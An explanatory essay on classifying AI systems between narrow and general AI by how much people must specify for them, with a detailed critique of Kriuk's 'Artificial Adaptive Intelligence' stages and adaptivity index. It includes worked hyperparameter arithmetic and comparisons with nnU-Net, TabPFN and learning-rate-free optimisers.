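# Classifying AI Systems Between Narrow and General AI by Autonomy and Human Specification

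## Narrow AI, general AI and what people decide for a system

Researchers commonly classify artificial intelligence (AI) systems as narrow or general. Narrow AI performs one task or a bounded set of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches people across most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Definitions of "narrow" vary. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to systems that can outperform humans on specific tasks, which leaves a mediocre chess program in neither class.

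Several proposals classify systems between narrow and general AI by how much people still have to decide for them. People make some of these decisions before a system starts work, when they choose its design, settings and task, and others while it runs, when they approve or correct what it does.

### Systems that fit neither class

Chatbots built on large language models (neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text) show why the division into narrow and general AI is too coarse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of the leading systems of February 2026 as "jagged". These systems conversed fluently in numerous languages, wrote code and reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, so they don't fit the definition of narrow AI as handling "one task or a bounded set". But they also struggled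 to count the objects in an image, to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Models have improved a good deal since February, but they are still hard to classify, because defining general AI by "most cognitive tasks" leaves open which tasks count and how to weigh an Olympiad problem against counting objects.

In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, the writer Robin Sloan argues that language models are already general because every earlier landmark system had one particular purpose. One of his examples of a single-purpose system is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. But Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, as "general-purpose AI" because people can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. "General-purpose" is a weaker label than AGI. The first edition of their report,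 *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes the two terms and classifies several systems of its day as general-purpose.

Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, concluded that tests for a completed general AI might be fairly straightforward (whether a robot can graduate from university, for instance), but that measures of partial progress were "more controversial and problematic". Any such measure requires defined terms. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance, so a claim of generality means little until someone states both the tasks and the level. The stated collection of tasks is the task distribution. A baseline is the reference system against which testers compare the candidate, and it is often one that specialists have tuned by hand for a single task.

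### What a person chooses and what a program learns

Suppose someone wants a program that names the faces in photographs, an example from Peter Denning and Ted Lewis's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019). The figures here are illustrative. The person collects 2,000 photographs of 20 people, labels each with the right name, and sets aside 400 for a final test. Each photograph is a grid of 64 by 64 grey values, so the neural network takes 4,096 numbers as input. The person gives it a middle layer of 100 units and an output layer of 20 units, one for each name.

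Every input connects to every middle unit, and every middle unit to every output. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it, and each unit adds a constant of its own. That makes (4,096 × 100 + 100) + (100 × 20 + 20) = 411,720 numbers. These are the network's parameters, and nobody chooses them one by one. They start out random. The training program then runs a procedure called backpropagation, which works out, for each parameter w, how steeply the error L rises or falls as w changes. It uses that slope to correct the parameter:

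new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The symbol η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. If a weight is 0.50 and the slope is 2.0, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 0.48. A learning rate of 1 moves it to −1.50, and with jumps that large the network may never settle. The formula changes w but not η, so a bad learning rate remains until a person or another program replaces it. A setting like this, fixed before learning starts, is called a hyperparameter. The width of the middle layer is also a hyperparameter. With 200 units instead of 100, the network would have 823,420 parameters.

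| Item | In the example | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and labels | 20 names, 2,000 labelled photographs | Person |
| Type and size of network | One middle layer of 100 units | Person |
| Measure of error | A penalty for low confidence in the right name | Person, or a default |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | Person, or a default |
| Photographs per correction | 32 | Person, or a default |
| Passes through the 1,600 training photographs | 20, hence 1,000 corrections | Person, or a default |
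| Test | 400 photographs held back | Person |
| Weights and constants | 411,720 numbers | Program |

Real projects have longer lists. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, adds how to set the random starting values, when to stop training early and how to distort images to stretch the training set, among other decisions. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such decisions and sometimes several hundred, and calls all of them hyperparameters "in the broad sense", even the design of the final test. The separate term "human specification" covers everything people decide for a system, including hyperparameters, design, training data, goals, prompts and supporting software.

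A default is the value that software uses when the user gives none. If someone uses a training library on labelled photographs and accepts every default, the library's programmers have already chosen the learning rate. Kriuk concedes that defaults often work and that experienced practitioners can skip most of the search for good values. But a default is still a human decision, even if the user doesn't see it, and a value that works well for photographs may work badly for sound recordings. Anyone who classifies systems by counting human-set hyperparameters has to decide whether to include defaults.

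With language models, people make these decisions at different stages. Developers choose and filter the training text, then refine the trained model by rewarding the outputs they want. They also wrap it in a harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools, memory and instructions. Bengio and colleagues call much of this "scaffolding". Finally, the user writes a prompt. Kriuk considers choosing a prompt template another form of hyperparameter selection, and writes, "The human has been moved, not removed." This is only partly convincing, because although a user who sets out a step-by-step method does part of the system's work, one who only states the job gives the system no more than a human expert would need.

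### Configuring itself and running alone

"Autonomy" covers two properties, and a system can have one without the other. Self-configuration means a system chooses its own settings or structure for a task. Operational autonomy means a system acts without human approval or correction while it runs.

A computer-controlled thermostat has operational autonomy but no self-configuration. It reads a sensor and switches the heating on and off all winter without anyone approving each switch. But the feedback never alters its function, as Denning and Lewis point out in the American Scientist article, and the thermostat cannot learn actions its makers didn't build in.

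AutoClass, a program that Peter Cheeseman and colleagues built at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1988, is close to the opposite of the face-labelling example, in which a person supplied the 20 names. It sorted 5,425 observations from an infrared telescope into classes that it derived from the data, with none specified in advance. All but one of these classes agreed with astronomers' existing classification, and the exception counted as a new discovery. AutoClass took no action based on the classes, which it produced for scientists to examine. Its self-configuration was also modest, since Cheeseman's team had chosen the statistical method.

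Both properties come in degrees. Mökander and colleagues make a similar point about a 2020 definition from the engineering body IEEE, which requires an AI system to work with little or no human intervention and to adapt to its context. They note that some systems act entirely alone, while others only make recommendations to an operator who has the final say. Adaptation in the IEEE's sense is looser than self-configuration, because a system can adjust its behaviour to circumstances without changing the settings people chose.

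The two properties also require different evidence. To measure self-configuration, a tester gives the system an unfamiliar task and records what people had to set before it worked. The tester measures operational autonomy by letting the system run and recording how often people stepped in. A machine that people spent years designing can run for months without help, so high operational autonomy is little evidence of self-configuration.

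### Switch, ladder and matrix

A classification can be a yes-or-no question, a set of ranked levels or a grid of several dimensions, which Mökander and colleagues call the Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix. They reviewed schemes that organisations use to decide which systems their AI rules should cover, and judged each form by whether it suits its purpose, is simple to apply and stays valid as technology changes.

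A Switch lists requirements that are each necessary and together sufficient, so a system either qualifies or does not. The IEEE definition is a Switch, and it excludes, for example, a non-adaptive program that only arranges information for a human decision-maker. A Switch is easy to remember and apply, but it draws one line across a continuous range, so it tends to include too much or too little. "Narrow or general" is also a Switch, and it handles cases like the jagged chatbot badly.

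The Ladder ranks systems by a single variable. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five rungs based on potential for harm. Applications on the lowest rung would need no special measures, while those on the highest would face a complete or partial ban. The Matrix rates a system on several dimensions. The version from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the context of deployment, the data, the model, and the task and output, each with subdivisions. A Matrix captures more about a system than the other forms do, but it takes a good deal of staff time and goes out of date faster because its categories depend on current technology. The European Union's draft AI Act combined two forms, first using a Switch to decide what counted as AI and then a Ladder to sort it by risk.

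The Ladders in that review rank risk, while classifications of capability and autonomy use the same form to rank those properties instead. Kriuk's four stages of machine intelligence form a ladder whose lower rungs depend on the hyperparameters people must set, whereas Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI form a matrix of performance and generality. A ladder ranks systems by a single property, so placing the thermostat and AutoClass on a ladder of "autonomy" requires somebody to decide first how much weight to give self-configuration relative to unsupervised running. A matrix gives each property its own axis, but it may offer no single answer about which system is more advanced.

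### Other names for the gap

Some proposed categories use criteria other than human specification, or combine it with something else. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested the category "artificial capable intelligence" for systems between existing AI and AGI, judged by their results in the world. To pass his test, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, though a person could still approve various points, open the bank account and sign. The test therefore limits human decisions during the run, but not those made before it. Suleyman thought in 2023 that such a system could be as little as two years away. In January 2026, by then Microsoft's AI chief, he still named it as the next big milestone, according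 to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

In *Toward a Broad AI*, Sepp Hochreiter writes that "broad AI" should considerably surpass narrow AI in transferring knowledge, adapting robustly to new conditions, reasoning abstractly and learning efficiently, for instance from a few examples. The definition is awkward for a category between narrow and general AI, because Hochreiter also requires that a broad AI successfully perform "any cognitive task", which is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. "Artificial expert intelligence", an informal label, is less demanding. It describes a system that can learn many related tasks within one field, such as different kinds of writing or different board games, without carrying that ability into other fields.

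In *An AI Learning Hierarchy*, published in Communications of the ACM, Denning and Lewis rank machines by learning power. One machine is more powerful than another if it can learn, in a reasonable time, to perform some tasks that the other cannot. The eight levels, from lowest to highest, are basic automation, rule-based systems, supervised learning (from labelled examples), unsupervised learning (without labelled examples), generative AI, reinforcement learning (from rewards), human-machine interaction and speculative machines that nobody has built. The criterion is clear, but the levels do not follow from it, and most are names of training methods. For example, in 2019 Denning and Lewis put the game-playing program AlphaZero at level 3, under unsupervised learning. The newer hierarchy puts it at level 5, under reinforcement learning, although the program had not changed. ChatGPT appears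 at two levels because its developers used both generative training and reinforcement learning.

### Four systems to compare

The same four systems serve as test cases for each classification. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables of data, predicts missing entries in a new table without further training. A driverless taxi carries passengers within a defined service area. A language-model coding agent of late 2026 takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it by reading files, writing code and running tests through its harness.

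## Artificial Adaptive Intelligence: a stage defined by human-set hyperparameters

In May 2026 Boris Kriuk, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published a monograph proposing a stage between narrow and general AI. Kriuk calls this stage Artificial Adaptive Intelligence and defines it by how few hyperparameters people have to set. The monograph synthesizes existing research and presents no new experiments or algorithms. Kriuk states that no existing system has zero human-set hyperparameters.

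The classification has three stages:

| Stage | Who or what makes the decisions |
|---|---|
| Narrow | People set many hyperparameters for each task |
| Adaptive | The system sets them and leaves none to people |
| General | The system also forms its own goals |

Kriuk treats AutoML, software that builds and tunes machine-learning models, as a related field whose methods adaptive systems can use, rather than as a stage in this scheme. An AutoML program doesn't count as adaptive by itself, partly because people set the hyperparameters of its search and partly because the search usually ends before anyone uses the model. If the data later change, a person has to start the search again.

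Whether a system is narrow or adaptive doesn't depend on how many tasks it can do. Kriuk's example of an adaptive system that isn't general is a program that solves one family of equations and picks its own step size. A very large fixed model that people prompt to play many roles is general but not adaptive.

### Three conditions

In Kriuk's central definition, adaptiveness is a matter of degree and is relative to a stated task distribution. A system is adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively with a baseline specialised for each task, its human-set hyperparameters stay the same across tasks, and it reconfigures itself using the task properties it has inferred.

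The performance condition excludes systems that need no tuning but do everything badly. A system must be competitive with the hand-tuned baseline, but it need not be superior. Kriuk would consider it an enormous achievement if a system reached 95% of the baseline's performance on each of a thousand tasks with no human tuning, even though it fell short of the baseline on every task.

"No hyperparameters" means none that people adjust to the task, so a system can still have fixed constants. In the face-naming example, a system violates this condition if somebody retunes its learning rate for each new collection of photographs. It meets the condition if a program works out the learning rate for each collection and people leave that program's own constants alone. Kriuk uses a stricter count when calculating the adaptivity index.

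The reconfiguration condition excludes a network that learned the whole task distribution during training and does nothing new when a task arrives. Kriuk calls such a system pretrained, not adaptive. But Kriuk also accepts learning from examples in the input as a kind of reconfiguration, which makes the exclusion hard to apply to models such as TabPFN. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains that people normally train a separate model on each dataset and tune its hyperparameters. TabPFN instead takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing entry in one pass. Its weights stay the same, and only the intermediate values it computes differ from table to table. If those values count as reconfiguration, TabPFN meets the condition, but so does almost any model that is given examples before it answers.

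nnU-Net, a program that outlines organs, tumours and cells in medical images, satisfies the conditions more clearly. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, developed its rules on ten datasets and then ran it on others without further adjustment. Across 49 tasks it set a new best result on 29, mostly against entries that specialists had optimised for the task in question. Researchers still use it this way. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) kept the default configuration on the grounds that manual changes would defeat the purpose of a self-configuring program.

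### Narrowness as a matter of who adapts the system

Kriuk also redefines narrow AI, which usually means AI limited to a bounded set of tasks. Kriuk calls a system narrow in a particular setting if a person has to change its behaviour from outside whenever a change in that setting calls for it. Narrowness is then a matter of degree, since one system may need a hundred interventions per deployment and another ten. It is also independent of ability, so a very capable system can be very narrow.

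This is why Kriuk describes foundation models, large pretrained models that people adapt to many uses, as mostly narrow. When a company wants a chatbot to handle insurance claims, someone writes the prompt, chooses which documents the model can use and perhaps trains it further on past claims. Kriuk calls the model flexible, because people can configure it for many jobs, but not adaptive, because it doesn't configure itself. The word "mostly" allows for what a model works out from examples on its own.

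Read literally, the definition does not class a thermostat as narrow, because a thermostat changes its behaviour without help when the room cools. Kriuk says elsewhere that the monograph concerns changes to the learning system, not changes in behaviour, but this definition refers to behaviour.

It is unclear when giving an instruction counts as adapting a system. *AlphaJet* (Kriuk, 2026) describes a program that designs aircraft from a written specification that includes mass, range, cruise speed, maximum size and number of engines. The monograph treats this specification as the task, so providing it doesn't count against the program. But it treats a prompt to a language model as configuration, even though a prompt may also only state what the user wants.

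Language models can also choose some of their own training settings. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a small model a few worked examples of a visual puzzle and had it decide how to train itself on them. It chose which rotated, flipped or resized copies of the examples to add, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and whether to measure the error on the whole text or only on the output. The researchers rewarded choices that led to a correct answer. On eight new puzzles with five attempts each, the model succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before the reward training and none when it only read the examples.

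The result is limited because the researchers wrote the menu of options, selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with good settings, and found that the best human-made configuration still did better. But the model did set hyperparameters in the ordinary sense, and it set them separately for each puzzle. Coding agents that design and run their own machine-learning experiments now make far more of these choices, so "mostly narrow" fits the systems of late 2026 less well than it fitted earlier ones.

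### Four criteria for a strongly adaptive system

Kriuk adds four criteria, and a system that meets all of them on a substantial range of tasks is adaptive "in the strong sense":

- Task-conditioned self-configuration. The system picks its own design, training method or settings from the properties of the task. A large choice of configurations isn't enough if a person does the choosing.
- Regime detection. The system notices when its conditions change in kind, for example when a financial market moves from calm to crisis, without anyone telling it.
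- Structural minimality. The system leaves to people only those settings that current methods cannot infer from the task.
- Preservation under revision. Adapting to a new task doesn't damage performance on earlier ones, except by an amount that the system can limit and report.

These criteria are stricter than the three conditions, which don't include noticing a change or keeping old skills. nnU-Net meets the conditions but not the regime detection criterion. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the images look different, someone has to notice that accuracy has fallen, gather new labelled images and run the program again.

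TabPFN trivially meets the preservation criterion because its weights stay fixed, so working on one table cannot harm its performance on the next. Its record when conditions change is mixed. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model's developer, Prior Labs, tested it on predicting rows from a later period than the labelled rows, or from a group missing from them, such as a new hospital. Conventional neural networks, tuned for each dataset and combined into ensembles, scored highest on both kinds of test. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other methods. These tests measure accuracy after a change, so a model could score well without detecting that anything had changed.

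Kriuk judges that most current systems satisfy parts of the self-configuration criterion under controlled conditions and little else. Foundation models do worst on structural minimality, because people decide so much about their training text, prompts and methods of producing output.

### Three ways to remove a setting

Kriuk sorts the methods for removing human-set hyperparameters into three "pathways", according to when and where the system makes the decision.

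Data- and task-aware configuration happens before training. nnU-Net is an example, though the monograph doesn't discuss it. The program measures the size of the images, the spacing between their voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and the proportion of each type of tissue, then uses fixed rules to turn these measurements into settings. The spacing affects the size of the image in voxels, which affects how large a piece the network should process at once, and the size of that piece affects the network's layout. The program then limits the number of pieces used for each correction to the network so that training fits in the computer's memory. Isensee and colleagues explain that people find these choices hard to make by hand because they depend on one another. The program also trains up to three network designs and keeps the design or combination that does best on images held back from training.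 The measure of error and the training schedule are the same for every dataset.

Structural and evolutionary morphing changes the design of the system, for example by letting a network grow. The face-naming network had a middle layer of 100 units because a person chose that number. A growing version might start with 20 and add 10 more whenever the error stopped falling but was still high. Each new unit would add 4,117 parameters: 4,096 weights from the image, 20 weights to the outputs and one constant. A person would no longer have to choose the final width, but would still have to choose how many units to add each time and define what counts as a high error.

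In-training self-adaptation adjusts settings while learning is under way. AdaGrad, a training method from 2011, gives each weight its own effective learning rate. If g is the slope of the error for a weight w, the correction is:

new w = old w − η × g / √(sum of all g² so far)

On the first correction, weights with slopes of 2.0 and 0.02 both move by η, because the formula divides each slope by its own size. Later corrections tend to shrink as the sum grows. The method replaces hundreds of thousands of possible learning rates with one, η, which a person still has to choose.

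In all three examples, people still make some of the decisions. Kriuk acknowledges this and counts a method as progress only if it removes more settings than it adds.

### Maturity levels

The monograph ends with a "maturity model" of five levels, which depend on how many of the pathways a system combines:

| Level | What the system decides for itself |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: people set every hyperparameter |
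| 1 | Values within a fixed structure |
| 2 | Values and structure |
| 3 | Values, structure and adjustments during training, with safeguards for stability and auditing |
| 4 | All of these, plus its own abstractions, a testable model of the world and its own goals |

Kriuk associates level 4 with general AI and places it outside the framework. The levels divide the middle stage more finely by spreading adaptive systems over levels 1 to 3. But no level covers a system that adapts only during training. A network trained with AdaGrad and otherwise specified by people is above level 0 but doesn't meet the description of level 1. Such networks are common because methods like AdaGrad are routine in deep learning.

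Of the four systems, TabPFN is the easiest to place. It adapts to each table within a fixed network, so it belongs at level 1. The driverless taxi is narrow in Kriuk's sense if engineers have to reconfigure it for every new city, however well it drives without supervision. AlphaZero's position depends on how much people changed its settings between chess, shogi and Go. The coding agent is the hardest to place because it can choose the structure and learning rate of a model it trains for a user, but its own weights and harness stay as its developers set them. It ranks high if the model it trains counts as part of the system, and low otherwise.

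### Case studies mostly by the same author

Kriuk argues that adaptive systems are achievable with current methods and supports this with eleven case studies from aerospace, finance, geophysics, and vision and language. Kriuk wrote or co-wrote the work behind ten of them, which doesn't make the results wrong. But the monograph offers little evidence that other researchers' systems fit the classification, and the original papers support the classification less well than the monograph's summaries suggest.

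MorphBoost makes predictions from tabular data by building a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. According to the monograph, it removes the need to tune tree depth for each task. *MorphBoost* (Kriuk, 2025) describes two modes. The standard mode measures how complex a dataset is and sets a depth limit to match. The "fast mode", which is the default, uses a depth limit of 8 and replaces three of the measurements with constants, so a user who accepts the defaults gets much less self-configuration. Users can also set the complexity penalties and how long training continues without improvement. The paper leaves automatic tuning of the "morphing" settings to future work. On ten datasets, MorphBoost averaged 90.1% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for XGBoost, a widely used program of the same type.

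AlphaJet is the monograph's main example of evolutionary morphing. It describes each aircraft with 25 numbers, starts with 120 candidates and breeds them for 150 generations, scoring each on aerodynamics, strength, stability and other properties. Only the aircraft designs evolve. The neural network and the search procedure stay the same, so the program does not reconfigure itself.

AlphaJet also relies on rules that a person worked out. The search always keeps the best aircraft of each of five tail types. When Kriuk switched this rule off, four of five runs had only one tail type left by generation 30, and the best designs scored lower. For single-engine drones, the search often put the engine in the middle of the fuselage with no visible nozzle, so Kriuk programmed it to mount the engine at the rear. Both rules stay the same across missions, which the definition permits, but they are human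 specification and the program's results depend on them.

### The argument about scale

Kriuk argues that larger models and more training data won't be enough to get from narrow to general AI, though many researchers expect them to be. In this account, general AI requires coverage of many tasks, self-configuration (which Kriuk calls "autonomy") and the ability to change structure. Scale provides coverage but little self-configuration, because people still write the prompts and training recipes. It provides no structural change, because designers fix the architecture before training starts.

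The conclusion follows if general AI needs all three properties and scale fails to supply two of them. TabPFN is a useful test of the claim about self-configuration. The original version had 26 million parameters and handled tables of up to 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million and handles a million rows. Prior Labs compared it with AutoGluon, an AutoML system that tunes and combines many models, on a benchmark of 51 datasets. TabPFN-3.5 took a fifth of the time and scored 130 Elo points higher, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 68% of head-to-head comparisons. So a pretrained network with a fixed structure can do without the tuning that competing systems need, at least on standard tables.

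Model size only partly explains these results. Version 2 of TabPFN was smaller than the original, at 7 to 11 million parameters, but handled ten times as many rows. For version 3.5, Prior Labs doubled the network's width but also changed how it encodes numbers and redesigned the artificial tables it learns from. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that pretrained models hardly configure themselves, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that scale alone won't make them do so.

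As Kriuk says, a network like TabPFN doesn't alter its own structure, but the monograph doesn't show that general AI would need to do so. Under the usual definition, a fixed network would be general AI if it matched people across most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones.

As a supporting argument, Kriuk claims that most of the unsolved problems on the way to general AI are really adaptivity problems. Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones fits this description well, but other problems fit only because Kriuk stretches the meaning of "adaptivity". For instance, Kriuk describes models' confidence in wrong answers as a failure "to adapt confidence to competence". That has little to do with who sets the hyperparameters, since a system that chose all its own settings could still be overconfident.

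### Whether a continuous scale contains a stage

Kriuk defines adaptivity as a matter of degree but also treats it as a stage, which requires a boundary. Kriuk suggests two. The first is zero human-set hyperparameters, a condition that by Kriuk's own account no system meets. The second is that the system makes "a substantive fraction" of the decisions about its behaviour, but Kriuk gives no figure for "substantive". A boundary on a continuous scale can be useful, as with the temperature that counts as a fever, but there needs to be a reason for placing it at a particular point.

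Zero human-set hyperparameters may not be the right target. Kriuk appeals to the minimum description length principle, a statistical rule for choosing between models. It selects the model M that minimises L(M) + L(D | M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. A model that is too simple leaves a lot of the data to describe, and one that is too complex takes too many bits itself. Kriuk infers that the data determine a best number of hyperparameters and that a system can have too few, which conflicts with defining the stage by having none. The principle also doesn't capture who makes the decisions, which is the basis of the classification, because a learning rate of 0.01 takes the same number of bits to write down whether a person or a program chose it.

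A more workable boundary would use the definition's condition on settings. A system would qualify if it performed competitively across a stated task distribution without anyone adjusting anything for individual tasks. nnU-Net meets this condition for biomedical images, though it is still narrow AI in the ordinary sense because it only outlines structures in those images. With this boundary, "adaptive" would describe how a system behaves on a particular set of tasks and wouldn't imply that it is partway to general AI.

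The order of the stages is also open to question. The step from adaptive to general depends on goals rather than hyperparameters, so the top stage is defined by a different property from the stages below it. Kriuk maintains that a system must be adaptive before it can be general, yet also describes large fixed models as general without being adaptive. Kriuk answers that this generality is brittle. That is a good reason to want adaptive systems, but it doesn't show that they must come before general ones.

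## The adaptivity index and its problems

The adaptivity index measures how little a system depends on human-set hyperparameters. Kriuk introduces it so that people can compare systems, or versions of one system, numerically. The monograph contains two formulas for the index. One multiplies a count of settings by a measure of performance, and the other averages over a list of settings. The two formulas can give the same system completely different scores, and Kriuk calculates neither for any of the monograph's eleven case studies.

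### The product formula

The formula that includes performance is:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of hyperparameters that people must set before using the system on a task from the stated distribution, and h_max is the same count for a baseline that specialists have tuned by hand. The performance ratio, ρ, is the system's performance divided by the baseline's, averaged over the tasks and kept between 0 and 1.

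Suppose the baseline has 50 settings:

| System | h | ρ | Calculation | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few settings, close to the baseline | 5 | 0.95 | (1 − 5/50) × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| No settings, much weaker | 0 | 0.60 | (1 − 0/50) × 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The baseline itself | 50 | 1 | (1 − 50/50) × 1 | 0 |

The baseline scores 0 however well it performs, because the index measures freedom from tuning and uses performance only to lower the score. The weaker system's score of 0.60 is harder to defend. The system reaches only 60% of the baseline's performance, which isn't competitive, so it fails a condition of Kriuk's own definition of an adaptive system. Yet it gets the same score as a system that needs 20 settings and matches the baseline's performance.

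The ratio ρ also depends on how the tester expresses performance. If the baseline names 99% of faces correctly and the system names 98%, the ratio of their accuracies is about 0.99. But the system makes twice as many mistakes, so a ratio based on error rates would be 0.5. With 5 settings out of 50, α is 0.89 using accuracies and 0.45 using error rates, and Kriuk doesn't specify which to use.

### Counting the settings

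Researchers who count hyperparameters get very different totals for the same method. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 16 for DQN, 22 for SAC and 24 for PPO, all well-known reinforcement learning methods, leaving out the design of the network. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) describes experiments that tuned a "full" set for each of these methods, with 9, 7 and 11 hyperparameters respectively. Neither count is wrong, since the shorter lists include only what the researchers set out to tune. But a system that matches PPO's performance and needs 3 settings scores 0.875 if PPO has 24 and 0.73 if it has 11.

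The choice of baseline matters just as much. A system that needs 10 settings and performs as well as the baseline scores 0.375 against DQN, which has 16 settings, and 0.71 against Agent57, a later method for which Adkins and colleagues counted 34. A researcher can therefore raise a system's score by choosing a baseline with more settings. If the system needs more settings than the baseline, the formula gives a negative number, although Kriuk defines the index as lying between 0 and 1.

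Kriuk calls the index "intentionally crude" and concedes that developers can game the count by turning settings into constants that they choose during training. More fundamentally, the number of settings may be the wrong thing to measure. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, argue that the trouble comes less from how many settings a training method has than from how much their best values differ between tasks. For example, a learning rate that works on every task needs no more tuning once someone has found it.

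Adkins and colleagues measure that difference directly by comparing a method's average score when people tune it separately for each task with its average score under the best single configuration. Suppose configuration X scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.3 on the second, while Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each task means using X on the first and Y on the second, for an average of 0.85. The best single configuration is Y, with an average of 0.65. The method's sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

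Developers often add steps to PPO that rescale its inputs or its estimates of how good an action is, partly because these steps are supposed to make tuning easier. All three ways of rescaling the estimates improved PPO's performance after tuning, but they also increased its sensitivity by this measure, which a count would miss. So some of the improvement was available only to people who tuned the method for each task.

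### The average formula

Kriuk's other formula starts from a list of the system's n hyperparameters. Each one gets a score s, which is 0 if a person chose the value or accepted a default and 1 if the system chose it on the basis of the task. Intermediate scores are possible. Each hyperparameter also has a weight w for its importance, and the weights add up to n:

A = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / n

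The formula has no performance term, so a system that chose all its own settings would score 1 even if it chose them badly. Kriuk says separately that a system should improve its index without losing performance.

The score also depends on which settings are listed. If a system chooses 4 of its 10 settings and all the weights are equal, A is 0.4. Suppose its developers then add 10 settings that each affect its behaviour only slightly, and have the system choose them all. It now chooses 14 of 20, and A rises to 0.7, though people still make the same six decisions.

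The natural reply is that minor settings should have low weights. If each of the 10 additions has a weight of 0.1 and each original setting a weight of 1.9, the weights still add up to 20. A is then (4 × 1.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.43, which is close to the original score.

This works, but somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can affect the index more than anything about the system does. In the original example, the system chooses 4 of the 10 settings. If each of those 4 has a weight of 1.75 and each of the other 6 has a weight of 0.5, A is 0.7, but with weights of 0.25 and 1.5 it falls to 0.1. Kriuk acknowledges that choosing weights is another human decision, and recommends publishing them, testing several sets, and preferring weights based on agreement among practitioners or on each setting's measured effect on performance.

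Measurement is the more objective option, but it takes a lot of computing time. To study four settings, Adkins and colleagues ran PPO and six variants of it with 625 combinations of values on five simulated robots, 200 times each. The total was more than 4.3 million runs, or about four and a half years of computing time on a single graphics processor. The results also may not carry over to other systems. The most useful single setting to tune for plain PPO controlled how the method combines short-range and long-range estimates of reward, while for three of the variants it was a learning rate. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* also reports that the importance of settings varies between tasks, so weights measured on one set of tasks could be wrong for another.

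### One configuration for every task

The formulas disagree most about a system that uses one fixed configuration for everything. Suppose developers fix all 40 of a program's settings, and users run it unchanged on every task. Users set nothing, so h is 0, and the product formula gives the program the maximum score of 1 if it performs as well as the baseline. The average formula gives it 0, because people chose all 40 values. Dreamer, a program that learns games and control tasks, comes close to this case. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

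The product formula counts only the settings that people must supply to use the system, but Kriuk states that it also counts defaults as human decisions, which partly obscures the disagreement. If defaults counted, h would be 40, and the score against a baseline of 50 settings would fall from 1 to 0.2.

When defaults are left out, the product formula measures how much a user has to set, which matters to a hospital that wants its own staff to install a program without hiring a specialist. The resulting score is poor evidence of self-configuration, because a system can score 1 without responding to the task at all. The average formula is better evidence, and it would give nnU-Net, the medical-imaging program, partial credit for choosing its own network layout.

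### Where the tuning effort goes

The strict treatment of defaults rests on a principle that Kriuk calls the conservation of tuning effort. In a system that isn't adaptive, any setting that a person doesn't choose comes from a default or, if there is none, from a search procedure, and somebody had to choose that default or design that search. So a developer's claim that a method has fewer settings raises the question of who does the tuning now.

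Training methods that promise to remove the learning rate are a good example. For a simple class of problems, the best constant learning rate over K corrections is

η = D / (G × √K)

where G is a limit on how steep the error can be and D is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. Nobody knows D in advance. A method called DoG estimates it from the farthest the weights have moved so far, and a related method, Prodigy, estimates it in another way. Both need an initial guess to get started, and in Prodigy the usual guess is one millionth. A person no longer sets the learning rate, but the method has a new constant.

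Kasimbeg and colleagues tested methods of this kind on eight tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. The tasks included speech recognition, translation and image classification. With the default settings from the original publications, only one method reached any of the benchmark's performance targets, and only on one task.

The researchers then looked for better defaults. For the two most promising methods, Prodigy and Mechanic, they drew 200 random combinations of the remaining settings for each of three training lengths and tried every combination on all eight tasks, for a total of 4,800 training runs per method. With the best combinations, the two methods reached the targets on up to four or five tasks. They still finished slightly behind NadamW, a conventional method with a learning rate, which had been through the same search. Removing the learning rate from the search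 didn't make good values for the other settings noticeably easier to find.

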